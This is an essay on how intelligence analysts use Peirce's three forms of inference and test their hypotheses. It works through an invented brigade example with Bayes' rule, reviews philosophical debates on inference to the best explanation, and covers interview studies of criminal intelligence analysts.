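# Induction, deduction and abduction in intelligence analysis, and how analysts test their conclusions

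## The analyst's task and the three forms of inference

Intelligence analysts turn information that others have collected into conclusions that a client can use to make decisions. The information may be an informant's report, an intercepted call, a satellite photograph or a newspaper article. Barbara Spellman (2011), in *Individual Reasoning*, a chapter written for the US National Research Council, describes the job as making sense of a complicated mass of information by explaining the current situation, reconstructing the past that led to it and predicting what may follow.

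The analyst's job is much newer than spying. The *Criminal Intelligence Manual for Analysts* (2011), published by the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), traces the job to the invention of the telegraph and the telephone. Before then, a client sent someone to gather information and waited a long time for a little news. Afterwards, reports arrived faster than the client could digest them, so someone else had to receive, evaluate and interpret them first.

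Researchers have studied analysts in national, military and criminal intelligence, who serve different clients. *The Work of the Intelligence Analyst* (US National Academies, 2019) lists the president, senior policy makers, Congress, the military and law enforcement as the clients of American national analysts. Each analyst usually has an "account", a subject that can be as broad as China's Communist Party or as narrow as the daily habits of one terrorist leader. Military analysts work for a commander, who needs to know what the enemy can do and how terrain, weather and the local population will affect operations. Criminal intelligence analysts work for detectives on particular cases and for police managers who plan further ahead. UNODC regards these analysts as investigators in their own right.

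Analysts also face different kinds of questions. The National Academies use a distinction from the intelligence scholars Treverton and Agrell between puzzles, mysteries and complexities. A puzzle already has an answer, such as the number of tanks a brigade owns, even if the analyst does not know it. A mystery has no settled answer yet because the outcome depends on future events, so the analyst can only forecast it. In a complexity, many actors respond to changing circumstances without repeating any established pattern. Analysts quite often mistake a mystery or a complexity for a puzzle and discover the error later.

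### Why the evidence is hard to use

An intelligence analyst with too little data usually cannot rerun an experiment to get more, as a laboratory scientist often can. UNODC warns that the information in a criminal inquiry is almost always incomplete and keeps changing, so the best an analyst can hope for is an inference as close as possible to the truth. National analysts have similar gaps and few ways to fill them in person, because public suspicion, administrative rules and sometimes the law restrict their fieldwork. According to the National Academies, long-range analysis often starts after the immediately relevant information has run out.

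Analysts have too little of the information they need and too much of everything else. They often choose what to read by its title or subject heading, so they may miss a report that a collector has mislabeled. When the reports they read contradict one another, they have to work out what further evidence would show which one is right.

Deception most clearly separates intelligence analysis from ordinary research. A general may well try to mislead the analyst by moving empty lorries about or feeding a story to a known informant, so a report that fits too neatly is a reason for suspicion. Several experts have compared analysts with medical diagnosticians, who also weigh uncertain signs when a mistake can kill. The comparison is weaker for deception, because a patient usually wants the doctor to be right. Time pressure also affects analysts, who often respond by leaving out some of their usual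 steps, according to the National Academies.

An invented case shows these difficulties on a small scale. After floods in the region, a foreign brigade leaves its barracks at night. The analyst's client wants to know why. Three hypotheses come to mind, a hypothesis being a possible answer to the analyst's question, held open for testing:

- H1: the brigade is on a scheduled exercise.
- H2: the brigade is preparing to attack.
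- H3: the brigade is going to help with flood relief.

Nobody outside the brigade's command can observe the reason directly. The analyst has to infer it.

### Peirce's beans

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished three forms of inference in *Deduction, Induction, and Hypothesis* (1878). His example uses three statements about a bag of beans: a rule (all the beans from this bag are white), a case (these beans are from this bag) and a result (these beans are white). Any two can serve as premises for the third, and the form of inference depends on which one the reasoner infers. Peirce called inferring the case from the rule and the result "hypothesis", and later "abduction".

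| Inference | What the reasoner has | What the reasoner concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Rule: every bean in the bag is white. Case: this handful came from the bag. | Result: this handful is white. |
| Induction | Case: this handful came from the bag. Result: this handful is white. | Rule: every bean in the bag is white. |
| Abduction | Rule: every bean in the bag is white. Result: this handful is white. | Case: this handful came from the bag. |

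**Deduction** is inference in which the conclusion must be true if the premises are true. Given the rule and the case, nobody needs to look at the handful. Deduction adds no new facts, only bringing out what the premises already contain. Analysts use it to turn a hypothesis into something to look for. Suppose an attack would require the army to cancel leave. Then if H2 is true, the army has cancelled leave, and the analyst can ask collectors to check. If soldiers are still taking leave, H2 is false. If the army has cancelled leave, H2 remains possible but unproved, because the army might also cancel leave for flood relief.

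The argument about leave is valid, but it is worthless if its premise is false. The premise would be false if this particular army were willing to attack with whoever was in barracks, or to let leave continue to preserve surprise. Peirce noticed a subtler problem with premises that hold only most of the time. If a hypothesis strictly implies a result, the absence of the result refutes the hypothesis, but if the hypothesis only makes the result probable, the absence of the result does not automatically make the hypothesis improbable. If armies usually but not always cancel leave before attacking, normal leave no longer rules out an attack, and the analyst has to judge how far it lowers the probability of one.

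**Induction** is inference from observed cases to a general pattern or to the next case, and its conclusion is probable, not certain. Peirce draws a handful of beans from a bag of unknown contents, finds that two-thirds of them are white and concludes that about two-thirds of the beans in the bag are white. This conclusion covers beans he has never seen, so he could not have deduced it from the handful alone. Similarly, the analyst sees from the brigade's record that most past night departures were exercises and infers that this one probably is too. This favours H1 before any new report has come in.

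A handful from the top of the bag may not resemble what is at the bottom. UNODC lists inadequate sampling, which means relying on too few or unrepresentative cases, among the common fallacies. For example, if the brigade's earlier departures took place in ordinary weeks and this one follows a flood, the analyst has to decide whether they are the same kind of event. An opponent can also exploit a pattern, since an army known for its night exercises can use them as cover for an attack.

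Long experience alone does not fix this. Spellman reports that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had seemed to disagree about expert intuition, agreed that it works well when the environment is predictable and the person has had the chance to learn its regularities through repeated exposure and feedback. An analyst who watched a dozen departures but never learned their purpose has had no such feedback.

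**Abduction** is inference from a puzzling observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. Peirce walks into a room, sees a handful of white beans on the table, finds that one of the bags there holds only white beans, and guesses that the handful came from that bag. The guess could easily be wrong, but unlike the conclusions of the other two forms, it concerns a fact of a different kind from anything observed. In another of Peirce's examples, someone has written an anonymous message on a torn piece of paper, and a search of the suspect's desk turns up a piece whose torn edge fits it exactly. Investigators can see that the edges match, but they have to infer who wrote the message. Peirce called this step from the paper's shape to its owner "bolder" and "more perilous" than induction.

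The question about the brigade requires the same kind of step, because the client is asking about a purpose and the collectors have seen only a departure. The departure is puzzling, and an exercise, an attack or flood relief would each explain it. Abduction ends when the analyst has written down these three explanations, each of which is still only a suspicion. Its most serious failure occurs when the true explanation is missing from the list. For example, the brigade may have left because its own barracks were flooding. An analyst who has not thought of that will test H1, H2 and H3 carefully and still report the wrong answer.

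### Proposing a hypothesis and accepting one

Thinking of flood relief as a possible explanation is different from concluding that the brigade is on flood relief. Philosophers have called both "abduction," which has caused a good deal of confusion.

Peirce's mature account of abduction concerns how hypotheses are proposed. Igor Douven sets out the argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*: a surprising fact C is observed; if A were true, C would be expected; therefore there is reason to suspect that A is true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that this cannot be how anyone gets a new idea, because A already appears in the premises, so someone must have thought of it beforehand. One reply is that the argument selects which ideas deserve a test. Frankfurt rejected that too, because infinitely many hypotheses might account for any given fact.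 Douven doubts this objection, since far fewer would explain the fact satisfactorily. Mohammadian's *Beyond the Instinct-Inference Dichotomy* calls the two readings "generative" and "pursuitworthiness" and tries to reconcile them. An intelligence office has to do both jobs, since someone must think of flood relief as an explanation and someone must decide whether it is worth a collector's time.

Inference to the best explanation goes further, to accepting the hypothesis that explains the evidence better than its rivals. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), Douven gives the textbook rule: given evidence E and candidate explanations H1 to Hn, infer the truth of whichever candidate best explains E. "Best" usually means doing well on balance across virtues such as simplicity, generality and agreement with established theories, though Douven concedes that philosophers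 do not understand any of these especially well.

A more serious problem is that the rule compares only the explanations somebody has thought of, so it may select what the philosopher Bas van Fraassen called "the best of a bad lot". The rule is reliable only if the best explanation on the list is usually the best one there is, and Douven sees little reason to assume that it is. In the brigade case, the analyst again omits the flooded barracks, but now draws a firm conclusion from the remaining explanations.

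New facts can also overturn an explanation that was reasonable when the analyst reached it. In Douven's example, two friends, Tim and Harry, fall out badly and are later seen jogging together. The natural conclusion is that they have made up. That conclusion loses its support when we learn that they are former business partners who still have money matters to settle, even though all the earlier facts remain true. Similarly, flood relief might seem the best explanation for the brigade's departure until a report places the column on a road leading away from the water.

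This casts doubt on UNODC's advice to build up a probability by adding premises one at a time. UNODC states that each new premise raises the chance that the inference is correct, from perhaps 10 per cent with one premise to between 15 and 25 per cent with two. That can be true only of premises that favour the inference. A premise about the direction of the column could sharply lower the probability of H3.

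Practitioners, like philosophers, use the terms for these forms of inference inconsistently. UNODC recognises only deductive and inductive logic, and describes hypotheses as products of induction. In one of its examples of induction, Mike Lee and Chris Wilson shared a prison cell and now live together, and a court has recently convicted Lee of supplying drugs from their home. The conclusion is that Wilson is involved in supplying drugs. The example does not give the share of dealers' housemates who also deal, so by Peirce's scheme the conclusion looks more like a hypothesis in need of a test. *Logic and Reasoning in Crime Analysis*, a chapter for crime analysts, also divides their reasoning into inductive and deductive logic. Peirce had trouble keeping the forms apart too. In *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903) he admitted that while writing an earlier paper he had focused so much on induction that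 he "forgot the peculiarities of Abduction".

The line between deduction and induction has also moved. Suppose two-thirds of the beans in a bag are white and someone draws one at random. Peirce classed the conclusion "this bean is probably white" as a deduction. Douven, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, classes such inferences as induction, because the premises do not guarantee that the bean is white. He distinguishes induction, which appeals only to observed frequencies or statistics, from abduction, which appeals to what would explain the facts, sometimes with statistics in support. By that standard, "most night departures were exercises, so this one probably is" counts as induction, and "flood relief would explain a departure just after a flood" counts as abduction.

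Writers on intelligence analysis disagree about whether analysts need to distinguish the three forms of inference. Leon Niemoczynski's *Applying Epistemology to Analysis* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, uses "abduction" for both generating and evaluating hypotheses, and criticises Randolph Pherson, a leading writer on analytic methods, for confining it to generation. By Niemoczynski's account, Pherson thinks CIA analysts no longer need to distinguish the three forms, because what matters is whether their work is useful. Niemoczynski replies that nobody can improve a tool without understanding why it works. Pherson is probably right that an analyst can reason well without the Latin names. But the brigade case gives some support to Niemoczynski, because the remedy for a mistake depends on which form of inference went wrong. More data on past departures will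 not correct a false belief about leave, and neither more data nor correcting that belief will supply an explanation the analyst has overlooked.

### Critical thinking and confirmation bias

Critical thinking means deliberately checking the evidence, assumptions and reasoning behind a conclusion, including one's own, chiefly to find such mistakes. Broader definitions are common. John Woods, in *Abduction and Inference to the Best Explanation*, cites one from a US council on critical thinking that includes analysing, synthesising and evaluating information from almost any source, which would cover nearly everything an analyst does. The narrower definition is more useful because it describes something an analyst can fail to do.

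Analysts have to check their conclusions deliberately because they don't notice their own biases. Spellman observes that people who look back on how they reached a conclusion do not feel that their prior beliefs, their boss's wishes or the order in which the information arrived influenced them, even though all of these have an effect.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice or give weight to evidence that supports what one already believes. An analyst who settled on an exercise in the first hour may look for the training calendar and never ask about leave. If a report of cancelled leave arrives anyway, the analyst may attribute it to a strict commander. Each step seems sensible on its own, but H2 never gets a fair test. Peirce's 1878 rules for testing a hypothesis were aimed at this sort of error. He wanted the investigator to pose the hypothesis as a question before making the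 observations that would test it, to avoid choosing only the kind of prediction on which it was known to do well, and to record failures as honestly as successes.

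## How the three inferences fit together in theory

Peirce came to treat the three forms of inference as stages of a single inquiry. In *A Neglected Argument*, a 1908 manuscript, the inquirer starts from a surprise and thinks over the facts until a conjecture that would explain them comes to mind. This is abduction, which Peirce by then called "retroduction". The inquirer then deduces what else would be observable if the conjecture were true. Finally, the inquirer uses induction to judge the conjecture by how well those predictions agree with experience.

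Only abduction brings in a new idea. Deduction spells out what a hypothesis means and induction estimates how much truth there is in it, but in Peirce's view neither adds "the smallest positive item" to the conclusion. Abduction, however, proves nothing. Peirce wrote that it "does not afford security" and that "the Hypothesis must be tested."

### The cycle at work

*Intelligence Analysis* (Tecuci, Schum and colleagues, 2016), a textbook that accompanies a software assistant for analysts, turns these stages into three questions. What hypotheses would explain the observations? If a given hypothesis is true, what else should be observable? How probable is each hypothesis, given what collectors then find? Analysts can rarely ask these questions just once and in order, because new reports keep arriving while they are still testing the old ones.

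In the brigade example, abduction has already produced H1 (an exercise), H2 (an attack) and H3 (flood relief). An army that expects to fight expects casualties, so under H2 the analyst would look for a field hospital. The same goes for H3, because floods injure people and cut them off from their doctors. An exercise does not usually need a hospital, although medical units sometimes go along to practise. The analyst asks for photographs of the place where the brigade has stopped and weighs what they show. If they also show the brigade's own barracks under water, the analyst has a new surprise to explain and goes back to abduction for a fourth hypothesis.

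Analysts cannot do the abductive step by trying every combination of reports. Tecuci and colleagues point out that N items of evidence form 2^N − (N + 1) combinations of two or more, which is 1,013 for ten items and about 1.27 × 10^30 for a hundred. Most of these combinations mean nothing, and the reports in a useful one may seem unimportant until someone puts them together. For example, if one desk has a report of floods and another has a report of a departing brigade, only an analyst who sees both can infer that the brigade may be going to help with flood relief.

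The deductive step is looser than its name implies. In the textbook's formula, the hypothesis *necessarily* leads to the evidence, but the book's main example shows that this holds only some of the time. In that invented case, a newspaper reports that a canister of radioactive caesium-137 is missing from a company in Maryland. The analyst suspects that terrorists will use it in Washington in a dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material. This hypothesis has five steps: the canister is missing, someone stole it, the thief works with terrorists, they will build a bomb, and they will set it off in Washington. Each step has alternatives. The reporter may be wrong, a colleague may have mislaid the canister or taken it for a project, and the thief may have been a competitor or an employee. Even if each step had a 50 per cent chance of being true, given the one before, the whole chain would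 have a probability of only about 3 per cent.

The analyst therefore tests one step at a time. If the canister is missing from the warehouse, it must have been there before, it must not be there now and nobody can have checked it out. If any of these were false, the hypothesis would be false too. The warehouse supervisor confirms all three. The hypothesis that the canister was stolen, however, does not imply a particular method of theft. A security camera shows someone loading a container into a truck, which suggests that the truck came in, someone took the canister and the truck left with it. The gate record does show a truck. If it had shown none, that would have refuted only this version of the theft, because an employee could have carried the canister out. An analyst who overlooks this may reject a true hypothesis because one version of it is false.

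Peirce wanted predictions that could be checked under conditions the inquirer can find or bring about. In another draft from 1908, he repeats his old rule that the inquirer must pick the prediction first, and adds that otherwise the reasoning "degenerates into Retroduction". He had explained in 1903 that going back over known facts is worth doing, but that agreement with them "proves nothing but the ingenuity" with which someone has fitted the hypothesis to them. In the brigade case, the analyst thought of flood relief because there had been a flood, so the flood cannot also count as a successful prediction.

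### An event and a report of it

Before weighing the field hospital as evidence, the analyst has to decide whether it exists. Tecuci and colleagues write E for an event and E* for a source's report of it, and they treat the step from E* to E as a separate inference. Skipping that step amounts to assuming that the source cannot be wrong.

The questions to ask depend on the kind of source. For a photograph, the main question is whether it is authentic, meaning that it shows this place on this date. For a person, the textbook separates competence from credibility. Competence means access and understanding, and credibility means honesty, objectivity and accurate observation. A lorry driver who saw white tents from the road may be honest but unable to tell a field hospital from a canteen. An officer in the brigade would know the difference but might lie. Deception can defeat both tests, because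 an honest and competent witness may accurately describe what the brigade put up for witnesses to see.

Even if the hospital is real, it supports no conclusion until the analyst connects it to a hypothesis. One analyst may reason that a hospital means the brigade expects casualties, and that expected casualties mean an attack. Another may notice that the tents stand near flooded villages and reach the opposite conclusion. Tecuci and colleagues hold that no argument from evidence to hypothesis is uniquely correct. If the analyst writes down each link, colleagues can see where they disagree, and the analyst can state how doubtful each link is.

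### Putting numbers on the brigade

Peirce called the weakest form of induction "crude". It relies on nobody having found a counterexample. Scientists once believed on this basis that no stones fall from the sky, and they abandoned the opinion only late in the eighteenth century. An analyst reasons the same way in concluding that an army won't attack in the flood season because it never has. In Peirce's "gradual" induction, the inquirer revises an estimate with each new instance. Bayes' rule is the standard way of revising a probability, and it also shows how the three inferences depend on one another.

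Suppose that the analyst, before hearing of any hospital, gives H1 a probability of 0.70, H2 0.05 and H3 0.25. These starting values, or priors, come mainly from induction over past departures, adjusted for the flood. Suppose also that the chance of a field hospital is 0.2 on an exercise, 0.8 before an attack and 0.6 on flood relief. All of these numbers are invented. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the chance of the evidence under that hypothesis, and then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1:

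P(Hᵢ | E) = P(Hᵢ) × P(E | Hᵢ) ÷ [P(H₁) × P(E | H₁) + P(H₂) × P(E | H₂) + P(H₃) × P(E | H₃)]

The three products are 0.14, 0.04 and 0.15, which add up to 0.33. Dividing each by 0.33 gives the probabilities if the analyst is certain about the hospital. The table's last two columns cover the case where the analyst has only a report.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of a hospital | Probability if the hospital is certain | Chance of the report | Probability given only the report |
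|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1: exercise | 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| H2: attack | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| H3: flood relief | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.39 |

If the hospital's presence is certain, flood relief becomes slightly more probable than an exercise. The hospital is more likely under an attack than under either of the others, but an attack is still the least probable of the three because its initial probability was so low. An analyst who asked only which hypothesis best fits the new evidence would have told the client to expect an attack. Still, the probability of an attack has more than doubled, and that may matter more to a commander with troops on the border than which hypothesis is most probable.

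The hospital is diagnostic evidence, meaning it is more likely under one hypothesis than another and so helps the analyst choose between them. It is four times as likely before an attack as during an exercise, but only a third more likely before an attack than during flood relief. A client who mainly wants to know whether H2 or H3 is true has therefore learned little. The analyst should next look for evidence that is much more likely under one of those two than the other, such as ammunition lorries in the column.

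Suppose that the analyst has only E*, from a source who reports a real hospital 80 per cent of the time and reports one that does not exist 10 per cent of the time. If the exercise hypothesis is true, the chance of such a report is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24. The same calculation gives 0.66 for an attack and 0.52 for flood relief. With these values in Bayes' rule, the exercise is again the most probable hypothesis, at 0.51.

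The source is fairly good, and given its report, the hospital is about 80 per cent likely to exist. But the exercise began 2.8 times as probable as flood relief, so flood relief can come out ahead only if the evidence favours it by more than 2.8 to 1. A hospital known to exist would favour it by 3 to 1, but the report favours it by only about 2.2 to 1. The report would be enough only if the source's rate of false reports were below about 1.7 per cent. An analyst who treats the 80 per cent as certainty will therefore wrongly conclude that flood relief is more likely than the exercise.

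This also exposes a weakness in the method that Tecuci and colleagues recommend. They see severe limitations in numerical probabilities and prefer words, on a scale from "no support" through "likely", "very likely" and "almost certain" to "certain". In their scheme, the force of a piece of evidence is the lower of its relevance and its believability, so an argument is as strong as its weakest link. By Bayes' rule, the argument is weaker than its weakest link. The hospital favours flood relief over an exercise by 3 to 1, and the report favours a hospital over no hospital by 8 to 1, but together they favour flood relief by only 2.2 to 1. When two independent witnesses agree, the rule understates the strength of their evidence because it counts only the stronger witness.

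Their doubts about numbers are reasonable, though, because moving just two percentage points of prior probability from flood relief to the exercise puts the exercise ahead even when the hospital is certain. Bayes' rule doesn't fix the priors, and most Bayesians accept any that obey the laws of probability, as Douven notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The philosopher Peter Lipton proposed setting them by how well each hypothesis explains what is already known, which would give abduction a second role, but nobody has worked out exactly how. Tecuci and colleagues also borrow Francis Bacon's idea of asking how completely the evidence covers the questions that matter. A probability of 0.45 doesn't show whether the analyst has asked two questions about the brigade or twenty.

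The calculation also assumes that the source makes mistakes at the same rate whatever the brigade is doing. That is false if the opponent puts up dummy tents. The effect here is small, because even if half of the attacks without a real hospital produced a false report of one, the probability of an attack would rise only from 0.10 to 0.11. But the same assumption could badly mislead the analyst when the evidence is something an attacker would rarely produce honestly, such as an announcement of relief work.

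### When the right answer is not on the list

The three probabilities add up to 1 because the analyst has assumed that the brigade is doing one of three things. If it actually left because its barracks were flooding, the analyst could not tell from the calculation that the true explanation was missing. Van Fraassen's objection to inference to the best explanation, that the best explanation may be only "the best of a bad lot", therefore applies to the calculation too.

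Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, including van Fraassen, argue in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (1997) that the objection would stand even if the best explanation of any set of facts were generally true, because people would still need a reason to think they had come up with that explanation. Van Fraassen thought that assuming they had would credit human beings with an implausible privilege, a built-in tendency to hit on the right explanation.

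One reply is to add a "none of the above" hypothesis, which makes the list complete by definition. Douven objects in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that such a hypothesis generally makes no definite predictions, so nobody can say how well it explains anything. In the brigade example, suppose the analyst reserves a prior of 0.10 for "something else" and shrinks the other three in proportion. The analyst must then estimate the chance of a field hospital if the brigade is doing something nobody has thought of. Once the hospital is certain, an estimate of 0.2 puts the probability of "something else" at about 6 per cent, and an estimate of 0.9 puts it at 23 per cent. The analyst has no basis for either estimate. The extra row is still worth having as a reminder to the client that the list may be incomplete, but it cannot measure how incomplete the list is.

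Lipton and another philosopher, Alan Musgrave, would accept the best explanation only if it is also good enough in itself. This excludes desperate guesses, although Douven points out that there is no agreed standard for "good enough". An attractive wrong answer can still meet the requirement. For example, flood relief is a satisfactory explanation of why a brigade would leave just after a flood, even if this brigade left because its own barracks had flooded.

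Theo Kuipers proposes a more modest conclusion. If we know only that one hypothesis explains the evidence better than the others considered, we should conclude only that it is closer to the truth than they are. An analyst can apply this by writing that flood relief explains the evidence better than an exercise or an attack. This is honest, but it only ranks the explanations and doesn't tell the client why the brigade left.

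In *There Are No Bad Lots*, Davey defends the rule by changing which explanations must be compared. In his example, someone wakes to a mess in the kitchen, is already angry with one flatmate, and blames that person without thinking of the other. The explanation is plausible and the angry person has thought of no rival, but the belief is not justified. Requiring a minimum number of hypotheses would not help, because an angry person could think of seven and still miss the obvious one. Davey instead requires the explanation to be the best of all those that are *easily available*, including any the reasoner would think of after a little calm thought or after asking a nearby expert.

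Davey admits that "easily available" is vague, but the phrase suits an intelligence office. An analyst could have found out about the flooded barracks by looking at a map or asking the colleague who follows the weather, so leaving them out was a failure of diligence. Davey also thinks that the best explanation must be clearly better than its nearest rival. Flood relief, at 0.45 against 0.42, is not. But his version of the rule establishes only that the belief is justified, and he accepts that a justified belief may not even be probable in fact. This limit matters more in intelligence than in science, because an opponent may have worked hard to keep the true explanation from being easily available.

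### The dispute over teaching abduction

Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), which still shapes analysts' training, drew on research into how people judge incomplete and ambiguous information. Niemoczynski thinks Heuer was wrong to treat the analyst's job as a matter of psychology. On this view, the job is to produce knowledge, and whether a conclusion follows from the evidence does not depend on how anyone's mind works. Analysts who admit a bias tell the client about themselves without adding any information about the subject being assessed. Niemoczynski concludes that analysts should learn the theory of knowledge, especially abduction.

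Niemoczynski is right that logic does not depend on psychology, but analysts need both. An analyst who favours the exercise explanation and never asks about leave has committed no logical fallacy. The premises are true and the inference from them may be reasonable. The fault is in which premises the analyst looked for, which is what the psychology of bias studies. It is also hard to accept that Heuer offered only mental tricks, because Niemoczynski spends much of the article finding logical errors in Heuer's best-known technique, analysis of competing hypotheses, which favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

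One of those criticisms is sound. A hypothesis may have little evidence against it because nobody has tested it, or because an opponent has hidden the evidence. Niemoczynski's example is the hypothesis that India is testing nuclear weapons. If a nuclear test always produced detectable radiation, finding none would refute the hypothesis, but a country that hides its tests may leave nothing to detect. Analysts can allow for this by estimating how likely they would be to find the evidence if the hypothesis were true. Suppose that a hidden test would leak detectable radiation 30 per cent of the time and that nothing else would produce any. Finding none then multiplies the odds of a test by 0.7, which counts against the hypothesis but is far from refuting it.

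His other charge, that the technique affirms the consequent, would also rule out every inference from a successful prediction in Peirce's third stage, because those inferences have the same form. Affirming the consequent means arguing that rain makes the pavement wet, the pavement is wet, and therefore it rained. This fails as deduction, since someone may have washed a car, but the evidence can still make the conclusion more probable. The hospital does not prove an attack, but it raises the probability of one from 0.05 to 0.12.

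In Niemoczynski's alternative, the "abductive hypothesis matrix", analysts rate from 1 to 5 how well each hypothesis fits each item of evidence, then choose the hypothesis with the highest total. For India he lists six items: ambiguous seismic signals, no radioactive isotopes, construction at known test sites, informants' reports of covert operations, a history of earthquakes in the region, and geologists who cannot tell a test from a natural event. Concealed testing scores 20, natural seismic activity 15 and no testing 11. Counting the evidence against each hypothesis, as in Heuer's technique, would favour natural seismic activity instead.

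These totals cannot show which hypothesis is more probable. Niemoczynski defines "natural seismic activity" as earthquakes and no nuclear testing, so whenever it is true, "no testing" is also true. "No testing" must therefore be at least as probable, yet it scores four points lower because by itself it explains none of the signals. Van Fraassen has long objected to inference to the best explanation because a more informative hypothesis may explain more, but it can also be false in more ways. Douven considers this obvious only when one hypothesis simply adds something to the other, as "natural seismic activity" adds earthquakes to "no testing".

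The matrix also favours hypotheses about concealment. The missing isotopes count against an open test but fit a hidden one, as would almost any other missing evidence. Peirce's remark about ingenuity applies here, because the analysts are scoring agreement with facts they already have. The matrix has no proper place for prior probabilities either. The history of earthquakes is one row among six and can add at most five points, however regular the earthquakes are. Niemoczynski presents the example as an illustration and leaves testing the matrix to future research.

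Part of the trouble is that Niemoczynski misreads Douven. Niemoczynski quotes Douven as placing abduction in the "context of justification", where people assess theories, and attributes this view to scholars of Peirce. Douven's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this of abduction in the modern sense, and says that for Peirce abduction belonged to discovery, where people generate theories to assess later. Cabrera's *Inference to the Best Explanation* makes the same distinction. So when Pherson confines abduction to generating hypotheses, which Niemoczynski counts as a mistake, he is using the word much as Peirce did. Niemoczynski also writes that the best explanation of a true piece of evidence is likely to be true. Douven gives this only as a necessary condition for abduction to be reliable, and says it is not sufficient.

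Pherson bases his case on usefulness, which is a fair test of a finished product, but an analyst cannot apply it while deciding what to believe about the brigade tonight. His advice on discarding hypotheses also relies on the distinctions he thinks analysts can do without. In a 2016 book that Niemoczynski quotes, Pherson says that one or a few items of "compelling inconsistent data" are enough to drop a hypothesis. Whether normal leave is compelling evidence against an attack depends on whether an attack strictly requires cancelled leave or only makes it likely. An analyst can understand that difference without knowing the word "deduction", so Pherson may be right that analysts don't need the vocabulary. Niemoczynski cites no trial in which analysts who had learned the three terms did better than those who had not.

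A different worry comes from policing. In *Critical Thinking for Intelligence Analysts & Police Officers*, Tuominen (2024) discusses how a "rush to judgement", or jumping to a conclusion before investigators have collected and analysed all the evidence, contributes to wrongful convictions. She calls this abductive reasoning. On Peirce's account, it is abduction without the deduction and induction that should follow, and Woods stresses that abduction alone does not justify asserting a hypothesis. A detective who suspects the husband and then checks where he was has reasoned abductively without rushing to judgement.

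Tuominen's wording does point to a real danger, which is that a good explanation can feel like a finding. Peirce himself wrote that the acceptance of a conjecture can range from merely asking whether it is true to an "uncontrollable inclination to believe". Douven cites experiments in which people who could think of an explanation for a possible event overestimated how likely it was. But one of the remedies Tuominen calls promising is to have investigators generate several hypotheses instead of one, and that requires more abduction, at the point where the detective has only the husband in mind.

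## What analysts report about their own past cases

Peirce's cycle describes how an inquiry should run, and researchers have interviewed analysts to find out whether they work that way. Most of the interview studies come from a group at Middlesex University in London, headed by William Wong, and several of the group's papers share the title *How Analysts Think*. The group belonged to VALCRI, a European project to build software for police analysts. Wong and Kodagoda (2017), in *From analytics to analytic reasoning*, put the project's full cost at €16.8 million. The researchers wanted to design tools around the way analysts think, so they asked analysts how they had reached their conclusions and did not try to measure how often those conclusions were right.

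### The Critical Decision Method

The Critical Decision Method is an interview technique in which an expert reconstructs a memorable past case. Gary Klein and his colleagues used it in the 1980s to study how fire commanders make decisions. The expert first tells the story of the case. The interviewer and the expert then put the events in order and mark the moments when the expert made a decision or came to see the case differently. For each of these moments, the interviewer asks what the expert noticed, expected and considered doing instead. Many interviews end with "what if" questions, such as where a beginner would have gone wrong.

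Groenewald, Wong and colleagues (2017), in *How Analysts Think*, chose memorable cases because people recall more about them than about ordinary ones. But an analyst's most memorable cases are unlikely to be typical. The interviewers also asked how each analyst had resolved the case, which leaves out cases nobody resolved and cases in which the analyst was wrong and never found out.

Hindsight is a further problem. *Reasoning in Criminal Intelligence Analysis through an Argumentation Theory-Based Framework* (Groenewald, 2023), a doctoral thesis from the same group, repeats Heuer's warnings that analysts overestimate the quality of their past work and that people who review an analysis afterwards think the events were clearer than they seemed at the time. Heuer thought these biases might be impossible to overcome. In a Critical Decision interview, analysts review their own work, so both biases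 could apply. An analyst who knows that a phone led to the killer may remember it as important from the start and forget four other leads that looked just as good.

If analysts remember mainly the explanation that turned out to be right and forget those they discarded, their guesses will look better than they were and their tests will look more orderly. The interviews also cannot reveal influences that the analysts never noticed.

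### Seven analysts and their inferences

In *How analysts think*, Wong and Kodagoda (2015) used the method with seven criminal intelligence analysts to learn how they organised information, combined it and drew inferences from it, so that software could help them build arguments. They describe their findings as "early observations". The analysts' reasoning seemed "chaotic and haphazard, and sometimes cyclic". Abduction, induction and deduction were "closely intertwined", and each produced outcomes that served as anchors for the others. An anchor is a fact or supposition that an analyst temporarily treats as fixed to move the inquiry forward.

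Passmore, Attfield and colleagues (2015) report in *Supporting the Externalisation of Thinking in Criminal Intelligence Analysis* that the seven analysts made some of their inferences at the same time instead of one after another. Early in a case, the analysts put together plausible explanations and built on claims they had already made. Those claims gave them a reason to look for new evidence, and they became more rigorous as the case went on. Some inferences narrowed the inquiry and others widened it.

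In Groenewald's summary, the analysts used abduction to create tentative explanations of the data they had, guided by their experience and goals. They used deduction to narrow the possibilities and check whether the data were valid and fitted the story. They used induction to develop tentative stories into stronger arguments.

Suppose an analyst makes an abductive inference, guessing that a murdered man's last caller came to fetch him by car. The analyst then deduces that, if the guess is right and the caller took the phone along, it should have connected to masts along the road to the man's house. The phone records show connections to the first two masts, which supports the guess by induction. But the third connection is in the wrong direction, so the analyst has something new to explain before finishing the first test. A case like this looks chaotic when described in an interview, but each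 type of inference still has the role Peirce described.

How intertwined the inferences look also depends on how the researchers define them. Groenewald reports that Wong and Kodagoda took their definitions from a 1994 book by Josephson and Josephson. An inference is deduction if it applies a general rule or knowledge, and abduction if it gives the most plausible explanation of the data. It is induction if the analyst seeks or collects new data to create an explanation or a generalisation. Under these definitions, an analyst who infers that a burglar probably lives nearby, because most burglars do, has made a deduction, even though the conclusion may be false. Douven would call it induction. Groenewald's thesis is inconsistent here, because it first defines deduction in the strict sense.

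Abduction and induction are even harder to tell apart. Under these definitions, an analyst who explains some phone records and then collects more records to improve the explanation has moved from abduction to induction. The only difference is that the analyst went looking for the second set of records. With definitions this close, a researcher would find the two intertwined in almost any case.

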